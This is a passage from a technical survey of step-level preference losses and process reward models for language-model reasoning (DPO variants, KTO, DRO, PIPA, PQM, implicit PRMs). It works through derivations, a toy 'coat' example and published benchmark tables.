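The frequencies form one distribution over all state–action pairs, so there is only one constant, $Z$. It still doesn't cancel when two attempts differ in length, because each action contributes a copy of $\beta\log Z$ and the longer attempt has more copies. Shi and colleagues therefore divide each attempt's discounted total by its discounted length, which leaves one copy on each side, and these cancel. The behaviour of the website or simulator also cancels, because it is the same for the policy and the reference model.

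What remains is the DPO loss with a weight on each action. For action $t$ of an attempt with $T$ actions, counting from zero, the weight is

$$\phi(t,T)=\frac{\gamma^t\,(1-\gamma^{T-t})}{1-\gamma^T}$$

With three actions and $\gamma = 0.5$, the weights are 1, 0.43 and 0.14. Even as $\gamma$ approaches 1 and the discount disappears, they approach 1, 0.67 and 0.33. Early actions count more because the frequency of a late state–action pair depends on the probabilities of all the actions that led to it.

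Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this derivation is approximate. An agent's state contains its earlier states and actions, so the policy can't set the frequencies independently, and the formula for $d^{\pi^*}$ may describe frequencies that no policy can produce. They write that, in general, "no loss function can rigorously optimize the RL objective" in changing environments with several turns.

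The coat tree shows the problem. With $\beta = 1$, no discount, and a reward of 1 for each of the correct final steps A1 and B1, the formula assigns 20% of the policy's actions to step A and 47% to steps that follow A. But the policy writes exactly one step after each A, so the two shares must be equal.

Dividing by length also changes the preference model, which now assumes that a judge compares average reward per action instead of total reward. In *SDPO*, Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025) object that Shi and colleagues don't justify this division. They also point out that DMPO applies the discount twice, since the occupancy measure already includes it.

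The experimental results are mixed. Shi and colleagues first used rejected attempts that often contained repeated actions or meaningless words. With Llama-2-7B-Chat, DMPO scored higher than DPO on a simulated shopping site (an average reward of 0.666 against 0.641) but lower on familiar household tasks (0.433 against 0.474). With cleaner rejected attempts, DMPO scored about the same as an iterative form of DPO on the shopping site (0.701 against 0.698) and higher on familiar science tasks (0.724 against 0.685).

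On the noisy data, DPO's scores fell quickly as the rejected attempts became longer, while DMPO's held up. Small values of $\gamma$, which give almost no weight to late actions, also worked best on this data. DMPO may therefore help mainly by reducing the influence of long, repetitive failures, and doing that wouldn't require a new penalty.

### Comparing segments of equal length

Ma and colleagues keep DMPO's penalty but avoid dividing by length. They train agents to negotiate and cooperate in conversation. GPT-4o finds a turn that hurt the agent's chances, and the agent replays the conversation five times from just before it. If the best replay improves on the original, GPT-4o picks out the segment responsible for the improvement. The researchers pair it with a segment of the same number of turns from the original conversation. Both segments then contain the same number of copies of $\beta\log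 Z$, which cancel. If $u(a)$ is now the implicit reward of one of the agent's replies, given the conversation before it, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\sum_{a\in \text{preferred segment}}u(a)\;-\sum_{a\in \text{rejected segment}}u(a)\Big)$$

SDPO still uses a shared prefix, because each replay starts from the same history as the original. The printed loss doesn't follow from the derivation. Substituting the occupancy measures would give the turns of a three-turn segment weights of 3, 2 and 1, for the same reason that DMPO gives early actions more weight. The printed loss gives them equal weights, which makes it ordinary DPO on two segments that share a history. Under the usual penalty, this loss is correct if "better" means that the segment and what follows it are better together, apart from errors caused by the other speaker's unpredictable replies. With that definition, the segments don't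 need equal lengths.

Ma and colleagues tested lengths directly. The agent was scored from 0 to 10 on how well it achieved its goal in conversations with a copy of itself. Before this training, it scored 7.81.

| Turns in rejected segment | Turns in preferred segment | Goal score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7.95 |
| 3 | 3 | 8.40 |
| 5 | 5 | 8.34 |
| Same as preferred | Chosen by GPT-4o | 8.56 |
| 1 | 3 | 7.77 |
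| 3 | 5 | 8.07 |
| 3 | 1 | Training collapsed |
| 5 | 3 | Training collapsed |
| All after the error | All after the error | 8.19 |

They take the poor results for unequal segments as support for their theory. But training collapsed only when the *rejected* segment was longer. A leftover constant would have the same size whichever segment was longer, so it doesn't obviously explain this pattern. Training may instead have damaged the model's ability to write by lowering the probability of many turns while raising that of only a few.

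In the same experiments, DMPO on whole conversations scored 8.28 and the plain DPO loss on the same data scored 8.29, so replacing the penalty made almost no difference there.

### Learning from answers without pairs

If each answer or step has its own label, a loss can train on it without a partner. The difficulty is that no second answer cancels the constant. *KTO* (2024) introduced a widely used loss for such data. Its name refers to Kahneman and Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. With $\rho(y)$ for the ratio of policy to reference probability, the loss on one answer is

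$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}}=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta(\log\rho(y)-z_0)\big)\big] & \text{if } y \text{ is good}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-\log\rho(y))\big)\big] & \text{if } y \text{ is bad}\end{cases}$$

$\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are the weights on good and bad answers. The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, estimated from each batch and treated as a constant in the update. Training raises a good answer's log-ratio above $z_0$ and lowers a bad answer's below it.

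KTO's weakness is that it uses the same $z_0$ for every question in the batch. Richemond and colleagues point out that this assumes the same partition function for all of them. Wang and colleagues prove a related result. With $\beta = 1$, KTO behaves as though the odds of a wrong answer were $e^{z_0}$ to 1, whatever the question. At the start of training $z_0$ is zero, which implies that half of all answers are right. Once the divergence reaches 1, the implied share falls to 27%. On the coat tree, the true share is 60% from the question, 80% after A and 30% after B.

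*Step-KTO* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applies the KTO loss to each step as well as to the whole answer. The step term uses the step's log-ratio and a reference point averaged over steps. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which sees a correct solution, labels each step right or wrong. The policy samples eight answers per problem, and training skips problems on which all eight are right. The paper reports an improvement on MATH500 from 53.4% to 63.2%. This came from several rounds of fresh samples, so step labels don't account for all of it. The step term also uses one reference point for all prefixes, although the share of right steps can differ greatly between prefixes.

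Richemond and colleagues learn the constant instead. Their method, Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), uses answers with numerical rewards and minimises

$$\tfrac12\left(r(x,y)-V(x)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^2$$

over both the policy and a value function $V$. This is the DPO formula for the reward, with $V(x)$ in place of $\beta\log Z(x)$. They prove that the loss has a single minimum, at the optimal policy and its value function, provided the data include every answer that the reference model could write.

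The formula extends to steps if we replace $x$ with a prefix and $r$ with a Q-value. In the earlier example of a hard and an easy prefix, subtracting the correct value, 4.62, from the easy step E2's reward of 4 gives the right target for its log-ratio, −0.62. E2 would then become less likely, as it should, without a sibling to compare it with. An inaccurate value function would shift the target, and the paper bounds the resulting error in the policy.

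Richemond and colleagues tested DRO on whole responses to general instructions, using T5 models with 770 million and three billion parameters. A judge model preferred DRO's responses to KTO's 63.4% of the time for the smaller model and 57.5% for the larger. KTO had less information, because it received only whether each reward was above or below the batch average, while DRO trained on the numerical rewards.

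A test within DRO better isolates the effect of the constant. In shorter runs, a version with one value for the whole batch beat the starting model 72.1% of the time, compared with 76.6% for a version with separate values. The win rate dropped to 55.5% when the value function shared a network with the policy instead of having its own.

PIPA learns a probability in place of a value. Let $g(s)$ be the chance that the next step from prefix $s$ is right, and let $f(a\mid s)$ be a policy that writes only right steps. By Bayes' rule, the chance that step $a$ is right is

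$$P(\text{right}\mid s,a)=\frac{f(a\mid s)\,g(s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}$$

Wang and colleagues train $f$ and $g$ together so that this probability matches the labels, token by token. The loss is the same cross-entropy that trains a PRM. The two networks share everything but their final layers, so $g$ adds less than 1% to the number of parameters.

Suppose every step on the coat tree inherits the label of its final answer. Starting from the question, $g$ is 0.6, and the ideal $f$ writes A 80% of the time because 80% of right answers begin with A. By the formula, A's chance of leading to a right answer is $0.8 \times 0.6 / 0.6 = 0.8$, which is its Q-value.

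With unlimited data, training only on right answers would produce the same $f$. When data are limited, the wrong answers help by constraining $f$ and $g$. This version, PIPA-M, assumes that right and wrong steps together follow the reference model, while a variant, PIPA-N, assumes that the wrong steps alone do. When Wang and colleagues fixed $g$ at 0.5 instead of learning it, accuracy fell from 78.2% to 73.5% on GSM8K and from 51.8% to 47.9% on MATH.

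### Two comparisons that disagree

Wang and colleagues compared the losses on the same set of existing solutions, pairing one right answer with one wrong one. "Step-DPO" here means the stop-gradient loss, because the two answers needn't share any steps. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one from DeepSeek and one from Qwen.

| Loss | Labels | GSM8K, DeepSeek | GSM8K, Qwen | MATH, DeepSeek | MATH, Qwen |
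|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Answer | 68.39% | 67.17% | 46.94% | 47.78% |
| Step-DPO | Step | 68.54% | 66.11% | 46.96% | 48.38% |
| KTO | Answer | 76.72% | 62.47% | 47.38% | 46.53% |
| Step-KTO | Step | 75.44% | 62.47% | 47.38% | 45.64% |
| PIPA-M | Answer | 79.08% | 73.77% | 50.82% | 51.60% |
| PIPA-M | Step | 79.15% | 74.91% | 51.94% | 53.26% |
| PIPA-N | Answer | 80.29% | 70.89% | 52.32% | 47.26% |
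| PIPA-N | Step | 78.70% | 73.84% | 52.54% | 49.06% |

Step labels barely changed DPO's results on the DeepSeek model. They improved PIPA-M's results in every column, by 0.1 to 1.7 points. But most of PIPA's lead over DPO appears with answer labels alone, so that part of the lead doesn't come from knowing which steps were wrong.

Learning rates may explain part of the lead over DPO on the DeepSeek model. Wang and colleagues tried three values and chose the lowest for DPO, a hundred times lower than the rate for KTO and PIPA, so an even lower one might have suited DPO better. On the Qwen model, all the methods used the same rate, and PIPA-M with answer labels still beat DPO by 6.6 points on GSM8K and 3.8 on MATH.

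Lin and colleagues' loss brought no improvement in Wang and colleagues' trials, so the Step-KTO row uses ordinary KTO for right answers and a stop-gradient version for wrong ones. It therefore doesn't test Lin and colleagues' method. The comparison needs no tree to form its pairs, but its step labels are Q-values from an earlier tree search. These are on a scale from −1 to 1, and a step in a wrong answer counts as good if its Q-value is at least 0.5.

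*PRO-Step* found a clear advantage for pairs. Its model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answers questions by searching Wikipedia over several steps. A tree search guided by a PRM produced 15,877 pairs of sibling steps. The DPO version trained on these pairs, the KTO version trained on the same steps split into 31,754 single examples, and a third version imitated only the preferred steps. The scores are the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference.

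| Training | PopQA | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | Bamboogle | MuSiQue | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on pairs | 40.5 | 38.7 | 44.1 | 36.8 | 12.5 | 34.5 |
| Imitation | 38.8 | 36.7 | 32.9 | 31.2 | 11.3 | 30.2 |
| KTO on single steps | 41.8 | 32.3 | 36.1 | 20.8 | 8.9 | 28.0 |

Even without Bamboogle, which has the largest gap but only 125 questions, DPO would lead KTO by about four points. *PRO-Step* concludes that contrast within pairs is essential, but the way it split the pairs put KTO at a disadvantage. A step is "preferred" or "rejected" relative to a sibling, while KTO treats it as good or bad in itself. If a prefix has three next steps, the middle-ranked one can win one pair and lose another, so KTO may train on it with both labels. KTO's learning rate was also a quarter of the rate used for the other two versions.

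The studies differ in both their tasks and the data used for DPO. *PRO-Step* trained DPO on sibling steps, for which DPO's derivation holds. Wang and colleagues trained it on whole answers and had to use the stop-gradient loss in place of Step-DPO. The results for KTO also don't generalise well. In Wang and colleagues' table, KTO beats DPO on GSM8K by 8.3 points with the DeepSeek model but trails it by 4.7 with the Qwen model.

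Neither study can separate the benefit of comparing two steps from the benefit of a shared prefix. A direct test would train on the same set of sibling steps with absolute labels in three ways, as sibling pairs, as pairs shuffled across prefixes, and as single steps. KTO's poor result could come from its crude reference point rather than the lack of pairs, so the test would also include PIPA or DRO, which *PRO-Step* didn't test.

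## Can a process reward model be trained on pairs?

A process reward model (PRM) can be trained on pairs, and the two steps in a pair don't have to follow the same prefix. A PRM outputs a score directly instead of deriving it from a policy's probabilities, so its loss has no partition function to cancel. Pairs that share a prefix are not enough on their own for most uses of a PRM, because they can teach it to rank the next steps after one prefix but don't determine how steps after different prefixes compare.

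### What sibling pairs leave undetermined

Write $r(s,a)$ for the PRM's score of step $a$ after prefix $s$. The Bradley–Terry loss on a sibling pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(s,a^+)-r(s,a^-)\big)$$

Mismatched pairs cause problems in DPO because a policy's probabilities must add up to 1 after every prefix, a restriction that doesn't apply to a PRM's scores. In the earlier example of a hard and an easy prefix, comparing E2 (reward 4) with H1 (reward 2) pushed the policy toward the worse step after both prefixes. A PRM can fit every comparison by scoring E1 5, E2 4, H1 2 and H2 0.

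If all the pairs are siblings, however, we can add any constant $c(s)$ to the scores of all the steps that follow $s$:

$$\big[r(s,a^+)+c(s)\big]-\big[r(s,a^-)+c(s)\big]=r(s,a^+)-r(s,a^-)$$

The loss is the same for every choice of $c(s)$, so no amount of sibling data can determine it. Each prefix where the tree branches has its own unknown constant. On the coat tree, these two PRMs have exactly the same loss on every sibling pair:

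| Step | First PRM | Second PRM |
|---|---|---|
| A (right) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B (wrong) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| A1 (right, after A) | 1 | −1 |
| A2 (wrong, after A) | 0 | −2 |
| B1 (recovers, after B) | 1 | 3 |
| B2 (wrong, after B) | 0 | 2 |

The first PRM's scores are the Q-values. The second PRM subtracts 2 from the score of any step that follows A and adds 2 to the score of any step that follows B. Both give A1 a 73% chance of beating A2, but the second ranks the wrong answer (B, then B2) above the right one (A, then A1). It does so whether we compare the last scores (2 against −1), the lowest scores (0.3 against −1) or the totals (2.3 against −0.2).

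A real network is unlikely to be this wrong, because it scores every prefix with the same parameters and tends to give similar texts similar scores. But the constants depend on the network's initial parameters and how it generalises, and accuracy on held-out sibling pairs can't show whether they are sensible.

### Which uses need a common scale

A pair-trained scorer can safely be used to choose the next step, because the candidates share a prefix. *Supervising the search process produces reliable and generalizable information-seeking agents* (2025) uses one this way. A document-search agent samples ten possible actions, the scorer rates each, and the agent carries out the highest-scoring one.

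Best-of-N selection is unsafe because it compares finished answers that took different routes. Searches that choose between unfinished branches are also unsafe, as are tree searches that average the scores of deeper steps into an earlier step's value. Using a score cut-off to find errors also fails if a score of 0.5 means something different after each prefix.

In reinforcement learning, the constants can change what the policy learns. The second PRM adds 2 to the score of whatever follows B, so a policy that maximises its total score would learn to begin with the mistake. Subtracting the average score at each prefix removes the constant, but only if the algorithm credits each step with its own score, not the scores of later steps.

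Three kinds of additional information can put the scores on a common scale:

- **Pointwise labels.** Cross-entropy ties each score to an absolute probability.
- **Pairs from different branches.** The coat tree has three groups of siblings and so three constants. Two comparisons that link the groups, such as A against A1 and A1 against B2, leave a single constant shared by all the steps, which doesn't affect their order.
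- **Consistency along an answer.** We can require a step's score to equal the average score of the steps that follow it. After A, the first PRM's scores average 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, which matches A's own score. The second PRM's average is −1.2, so this requirement would rule it out.

*LLaMA-Berry* (2024) trains a model on pairs of complete solutions, assembled from the human-labelled steps of PRM800K. The preferred solution in each pair is the one with the better-rated final step, with ties broken by the earlier steps. The model takes two solutions together and predicts which is better, without scoring either one separately. The survey by Liu and colleagues calls such a model pairwise. By that definition, a model that scores one candidate at a time is pointwise, even if it was trained on pairs.

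### Linking branches through complete solutions

He, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Process Verification for Large Language Models via Tree-Based Preference Learning*, combine sibling pairs with comparisons across branches. Their method, Tree-PLV, grows a tree by repeatedly expanding the most promising step, which it judges by the share of rollouts that reach the right answer. Two siblings form a pair if their shares differ by at least 0.375. The method then extends the better step with a rollout that ended correctly and the worse step with one that ended wrongly. If the two solutions diverge at step $d$ and end at step $n$, the loss is

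$$-\sum_{i=d}^{n}\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+_{1:i})-r(x,y^-_{1:i})\big)$$

where $y_{1:i}$ means the first $i$ steps. Only the first term compares siblings. On the coat tree, pairing A, A1 with B, B2 also compares A1 with B2. The second PRM above gives A1 only a 5% chance of winning that comparison, so training would correct its constants. The cost is an unchecked assumption that each later step of the right solution is better than the step in the same position of the wrong one.

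He et al. compared Tree-PLV with a PRM trained with cross-entropy by the Math-Shepherd method, using each to select the best of 64 solutions. Tree-PLV was trained only on GSM8K problems, so MATH500 tests whether it generalises to harder ones.

| Solutions written by | GSM8K, Math-Shepherd | GSM8K, Tree-PLV | MATH500, Math-Shepherd | MATH500, Tree-PLV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 68.0% | 76.1% | 6.6% | 18.2% |
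| Mistral-7B | 74.9% | 82.8% | 21.2% | 26.8% |
| Mistral-7B trained on MetaMath | 87.1% | 87.7% | 35.4% | 37.2% |
| WizardMath-7B | 89.2% | 90.1% | 39.8% | 40.2% |

Tree-PLV's lead is large for the two general models and small for the two trained on mathematics. The two methods also used different training data, so the lead doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. In a separate test, He and colleagues tried preference training on tokens, steps and whole solutions. All three always beat training on right-or-wrong labels for whole solutions, and steps worked best.

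*rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains its process reward model (PRM) on pairs of steps that share a prefix, except at the final step, where it pairs solutions from different branches. The system runs a tree search in which every step comes with Python code, and it discards steps whose code fails to run. After each prefix, the two steps with the highest Q-values become winners and the two with the lowest become losers, which gives four pairs. The winners must lead to a right answer and the losers to a wrong one. One line of reasoning rarely produces two different answers, so for final steps the method pairs the two right solutions with the highest average Q-values with the two wrong solutions with the lowest. These pairs train the PRM to compare complete solutions, which it must do when the system picks the one with the highest score.

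The PRM's output lies between −1 and 1, which also limits the constants. If one sibling always beats the other, the loss is lowest when they score 1 and −1, and no constant can be added to both scores without leaving that range. But a score of 1 in the middle of a solution may mean only that the step was among the best available. A good step in a nearly hopeless position could score as highly as one in an easy position.

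Guan and colleagues argue that Q-values from a search are too noisy to serve as exact targets but reliable enough to separate good steps from bad ones. To test this, they trained a second PRM to predict the Q-values directly, minimising squared error. The pair-trained PRM did better on all seven sets of problems, but by small margins. It led by 1.2 points on MATH500 (six problems) and by 3.3 points on AIME 2024 (one problem).

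*O1-CODER* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes pointwise and pairwise training for a PRM that scores steps in writing a program. Pointwise training uses cross-entropy to fit the PRM to each step's value from a tree search. Pairwise training compares sibling steps, and the resulting scores have no fixed range. The paper's proposed reinforcement learning reward combines the finished program's test results with a discounted average of its step scores. With the pairwise PRM, this average would include the unknown constant of every prefix the solution passed through, so some programs could get a higher reward because of these constants rather than because they were better.

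### Ranking the steps of a single answer

The Process Q-value Model (PQM) in *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (Li and Li, 2024) learns from the expected ranking of steps within a single answer, so it needs no siblings.

To derive the order, let $p_m^+$ be an ideal policy's chance of reaching the right answer when the solution is correct after step $m$, and $p_m^-$ its chance when the solution is wrong at that point. Li and Li assume that $p_m^+$ is larger. Take an earlier step $n$, and let $u$ be the chance that a solution that is correct after step $n$ is also correct after step $m$. Then

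$$p_n^+=u\,p_m^+ +(1-u)\,p_m^-, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p_m^+-p_n^+=(1-u)(p_m^+-p_m^-)>0$$

Later correct steps therefore have higher Q-values, because the policy has fewer chances left to go wrong. If $v$ is the chance that a solution that is wrong after step $n$ has recovered by step $m$, the same algebra gives

$$p_n^- - p_m^- = v\,(p_m^+-p_m^-)>0$$

Later wrong steps have lower Q-values, because less time remains to recover. The value of the question lies between the two groups, but much closer to the correct steps. Suppose the first step is correct 95% of the time, and the chance of success is 0.9 after a correct step and 0.1 after a wrong one. The question's value is 0.86, so a correct step raises the chance of success by 0.04 and a wrong one lowers it by 0.76. If $c_1, c_2, \dots$ are the correct steps in order and $w_1, w_2, \dots$ the wrong ones, the full ranking is

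$$\cdots<Q_{w_2}<Q_{w_1}\ll V(x)<Q_{c_1}<Q_{c_2}<\cdots$$

The derivation averages over all the correct solutions at a given point, so an individual step can break the order. In the coat problem, "10% of 40 is 4" is correct but lowers the value from 0.6 to 0.4. The order does seem to hold on average. Li and Li sampled 32 completions from each step of 256 solutions, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the ideal policy. Success rates were generally above 0.5 after correct steps and below 0.15 after wrong ones.

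The loss adapts the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to longer lists. If $C$ is the set of correct steps and $W$ the set of wrong ones, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PQM}}=-\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{t=0}^{|C|}\log\frac{e^{Q_{c_t}}}{\sum_{q=0}^{t}e^{Q_{c_q}}+\sum_{w\in W}e^{Q_w+\zeta}}$$

Here $Q$ is the PRM's score, and $c_0$ is the question, whose score is fixed at 0. Each correct step should score higher than the question, all earlier correct steps and all wrong steps. The margin $\zeta$ widens the gap between correct and wrong steps. With a margin of 4, an answer with one correct step scored 1 and one wrong step scored −1 has a loss of 5.22. Lowering the wrong step's score to −5 reduces the loss to 0.72. The loss doesn't rank the wrong steps against each other, because all steps after the first mistake are labelled wrong in the training data without being checked.

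Fixing the question's score at 0 puts the steps on a common scale, which sibling pairs alone don't do. Adding 3 to every step's score would now change the loss, so scores can be compared across different answers to the same question. The scores are still not calibrated probabilities. Li and Li define $Q$ as the log-odds of success, so a score of 0 would mean a 50% chance of success on every question, however easy or hard.

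In one example from the PQM paper, a solution to $x=\sqrt{11-2x}+4$ drops a minus sign in its fourth step. PQM's score falls from −0.07 to −5.45 at that step, while the probability from a PRM trained with cross-entropy falls only from 0.85 to 0.63. PQM's scores don't follow the prescribed order exactly, because the three correct steps before the mistake score slightly below 0.

### Does ranking beat pointwise training?

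Li and Li compared the losses on the Math-Shepherd data. Their most striking result is for solutions written by a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. With 128 solutions per MATH500 problem, the reward model trained with PQM at a margin of 2 picked a right answer for 51.4% of problems, compared with 39.8% for the one trained with cross-entropy. With eight solutions per problem, the figures were 47.6% and 43.6%, so PQM did better with more candidates and cross-entropy did worse.

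Much of PQM's advantage comes from the margin. The table gives accuracy on MATH500 with 128 solutions per problem. The models in both ranking columns were trained without the longest solutions, which make up about a tenth of the training data.

| Solutions written by | Cross-entropy | Ranking, no margin | Ranking, margin of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 42.0% | 36.4% | 44.6% |
| MuggleMath-13B | 37.0% | 28.0% | 37.4% |
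| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 39.8% | 46.6% | 48.2% |

Without the margin, ranking does worse than cross-entropy for two of the three models. Separating correct steps from wrong ones by a wide margin therefore seems to matter at least as much as ranking the correct steps against each other.

An independent comparison comes from Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*. Their own method also reads solutions backwards, but they trained ordinary PRMs with three losses as baselines. They used three base models and the same candidate solutions as Li and Li, which makes nine combinations for each set of problems. Averaging their results over these combinations, and over 8 to 128 solutions per problem, gives:

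| Test | Cross-entropy | Squared error | PQM ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 29.7% | 32.2% | 32.2% |
| GSM-Plus | 53.8% | 56.4% | 56.8% |

Ranking beat cross-entropy in 17 of the 18 combinations, which is strong evidence for a small advantage. But squared error, a pointwise loss, did almost as well, so most of the advantage over cross-entropy doesn't require comparisons.

The order of the losses was different for locating mistakes. On ProcessBench, cross-entropy had an average F1 of 28.7, compared with 23.8 for the ranking loss and 21.3 for squared error. Cross-entropy was best on three of the four sets of problems. One possible reason is that finding an error requires a cut-off, and a loss that fits absolute probabilities may provide a more stable one. The test used only one base model, with 1.5 billion parameters.

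Details of training may matter more than the choice of loss. Li and Li's ranking PRM averaged 40.8% on solutions from MetaMath-Mistral-7B. Zhang and colleagues' version averaged 32.2% on the same solutions, with the same base model and margin and nearly the same training data. Squared error did worse than cross-entropy in Li and Li's experiments, but better in the table.

### Step scores from labels on whole answers

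A PRM can also be trained without step labels. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, train a language model to score whole answers by their implicit reward, then score each step by the part of that reward it contributes. They call the result an implicit PRM.

The method works because the implicit reward of an unfinished answer is a kind of average over its possible endings. Let $p$ be the text so far and $u$ the remainder, sampled from the reference model. Then

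$$\mathbb{E}_{u\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(p,u)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(p,u)}\right]=\frac{\pi_\theta(p)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(p)}\sum_u\pi_\theta(u\mid p)=\frac{\pi_\theta(p)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(p)}$$

The sum equals 1 because it covers every possible ending. If $r(y)$ is the implicit reward of a whole answer, taking logs and multiplying by $\beta$ gives the score of the prefix:

$$q(p)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{u\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r(p,u)/\beta}\big]$$

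A large $\beta$ brings $q$ close to the ordinary average of the final scores, and a small one brings it close to the maximum. The average corresponds to the soft labels that Math-Shepherd computes from rollouts, and the maximum to its hard labels. A step's reward is the change in $q$ over that step, which equals the sum of its tokens' implicit rewards.

The scores are therefore consistent along an answer by construction, so prefixes of answers to the same question share a scale. But this is true of any two language models, trained or not, so we can't tell from it whether the scores for finished answers are right.

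Yuan and colleagues trained versions with several losses. The DPO version needs a right and a wrong answer to the same question. The cross-entropy version can use single answers, but it treats $\sigma(r(y))$ as the probability that the answer is right, so the missing constant becomes a problem again. In the coat problem, the reference model is right 60% of the time. A trained model that was always right would raise the total probability of right answers by a factor of only 1/0.6. With $\beta=1$, the average implicit reward of right answers therefore couldn't exceed log(1/0.6) = 0.51, which corresponds to a 62% chance of being right. The scores can still rank answers to the same question, which is enough for best-of-N selection.

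Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the training solutions, eight for each of 33,000 problems. Yuan and colleagues ranked solutions by their lowest step reward when selecting one. The first column of results shows accuracy on MATH500, averaged over three solution-writing models and over 4, 16 and 64 solutions per problem. The second shows how well each trained model solved the problems itself.

| Training | Selecting solutions | Solving problems |
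|---|---|---|
| None (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) | 45.8% | 45.2% |
| KTO | 45.7% | 46.6% |
| Cross-entropy | 48.4% | 28.6% |
| DPO | 50.4% | 25.8% |
| Math-Shepherd PRM, same solutions | 47.8% | n/a |

The DPO version beat the PRM trained on rollout labels by 2.6 points, and the cross-entropy version by 0.6. Math-Shepherd took about 39 times as much computation for data collection and training as the cross-entropy version. However, some of the selection ability existed before training. The untrained model in the first row, which scored solutions by the probability it assigned them, did as well as the KTO version.

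The models that were best at scoring answers were the worst at solving problems. Selecting an answer depends only on how the answers' probabilities changed relative to the reference model, so a model can rank answers well even if training made both right and wrong ones less likely.

Adding step labels from Math-Shepherd did not help the DPO version, whose average fell from 50.4% to 50.1%. Yuan and colleagues caution that the labels were noisy and that a different training method might have made better use of them.

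PRIME (2025) uses an implicit PRM to provide step rewards in reinforcement learning. Implicit rewards suit this purpose because the PRM can be retrained as the policy changes, using only labels from a program that checks final answers. The step rewards add up to the PRM's reward for the whole answer, so if the PRM scores whole answers badly, the step rewards will be wrong too.

### Making intermediate scores predict the final one

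An ordinary reward model for whole responses is called explicit because it has a separate output layer for the score. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* compares explicit and implicit models trained on the same preference pairs from a general dataset. It measures how often each model scores the right response higher when given both responses in full, and when given only the first half of each. It also introduces a third method, temporally coherent reward modelling (TCRM).

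| Base model | Text read | Explicit | Implicit (DPO) | TCRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | All | 83.9% | 78.2% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Half | 48.0% | 73.6% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | All | 90.3% | 83.0% | 90.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | Half | 52.0% | 77.8% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | All | 93.5% | 82.6% | 93.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | Half | 60.1% | 78.3% | 88.9% |

On full responses, the implicit model is less accurate than the explicit one at every size, and the gap grows from 6 points to 11. The implicit model also gets worse at larger sizes on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, which suggests that the weakness isn't limited to one dataset. But the explicit model does little better than guessing on half a response. Its training loss uses only the score at the last token, so it isn't trained to give meaningful scores at earlier tokens.

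TCRM keeps the Bradley–Terry loss on the last token and adds two penalties. Write $r_k$ for the score after token $k$, $r_K$ for the final score, and sg for the stop-gradient operator, as before. For each response, the penalties are

$$\sum_{k<K}\big(r_k-\mathrm{sg}[r_K]\big)^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{k<K}\big(r_k-\mathrm{sg}[r_{k+1}]\big)^2$$

each with an adjustable weight. The first trains every score to predict the final one. Because the average is the prediction with the smallest squared error, the ideal score of a prefix is the average final score of the responses that continue it. The second trains each score to predict the next, which reduces noise. The stop-gradient operator keeps the final score from drifting towards the less informed early ones.

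Pairs of whole responses can therefore produce scores for steps, but these scores reflect the training data rather than the policy. Suppose we train on the coat problem with one right and one wrong answer in each pair, and the final scores are 1 and 0. Step A appears in 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, so its ideal score is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3) = 0.73, while its Q-value is 0.8. Step B's ideal score is 0.22, while its Q-value is 0.3. The scores rank the steps correctly, but pairing makes both scores lower than the Q-values. The scores for each question are also determined only up to a constant, because adding the same amount to all of them changes neither the loss nor the penalties.

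In one test, a response listed the Fibonacci numbers but wrote 10 in place of 8. TCRM's score dropped sharply at the error and partly recovered over the correct numbers that followed. On ProcessBench, an 8-billion-parameter TCRM model trained on the implicit PRM's mathematics data averaged an F1 of 44.9. Implicit PRMs of the same size scored 43.2 with DPO and 42.8 with cross-entropy. The earlier 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on filtered step labels reached 73.5, so labels on whole answers still work much less well than step labels for finding mistakes.

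## When can rejection sampling or reinforcement learning replace step-level pairs?

Rejection sampling can replace step-level pairs when the model already solves most of its training problems and its right answers usually contain sound steps. Reinforcement learning can replace them when a program can check new answers with little compute. It still has to account for some prefixes being easier than others, which it does by subtracting an estimate of each prefix's value. With step-level pairs, no estimate is needed because both steps share a prefix, so the constant that depends on it cancels.

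### Imitating answers that pass a check

In rejection sampling, the model writes many answers to each question, a program keeps those with the right final answer, and the model trains to imitate them. The loss on each kept answer is $-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. Answers don't need to be paired, and the loss has no partition function because it fits the policy directly to how often each step occurs among the kept answers.

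With unlimited samples, one round of rejection sampling multiplies the probability of each step by $Q(s,a)/V(s)$, where $Q$ and $V$ are success rates under the old policy. On the coat tree, this gives the same policy as PIPA's ideal $f$, which writes the correct step A 80% of the time and the mistake B 20%. Imitating successful samples therefore gives some credit to individual steps without step labels.

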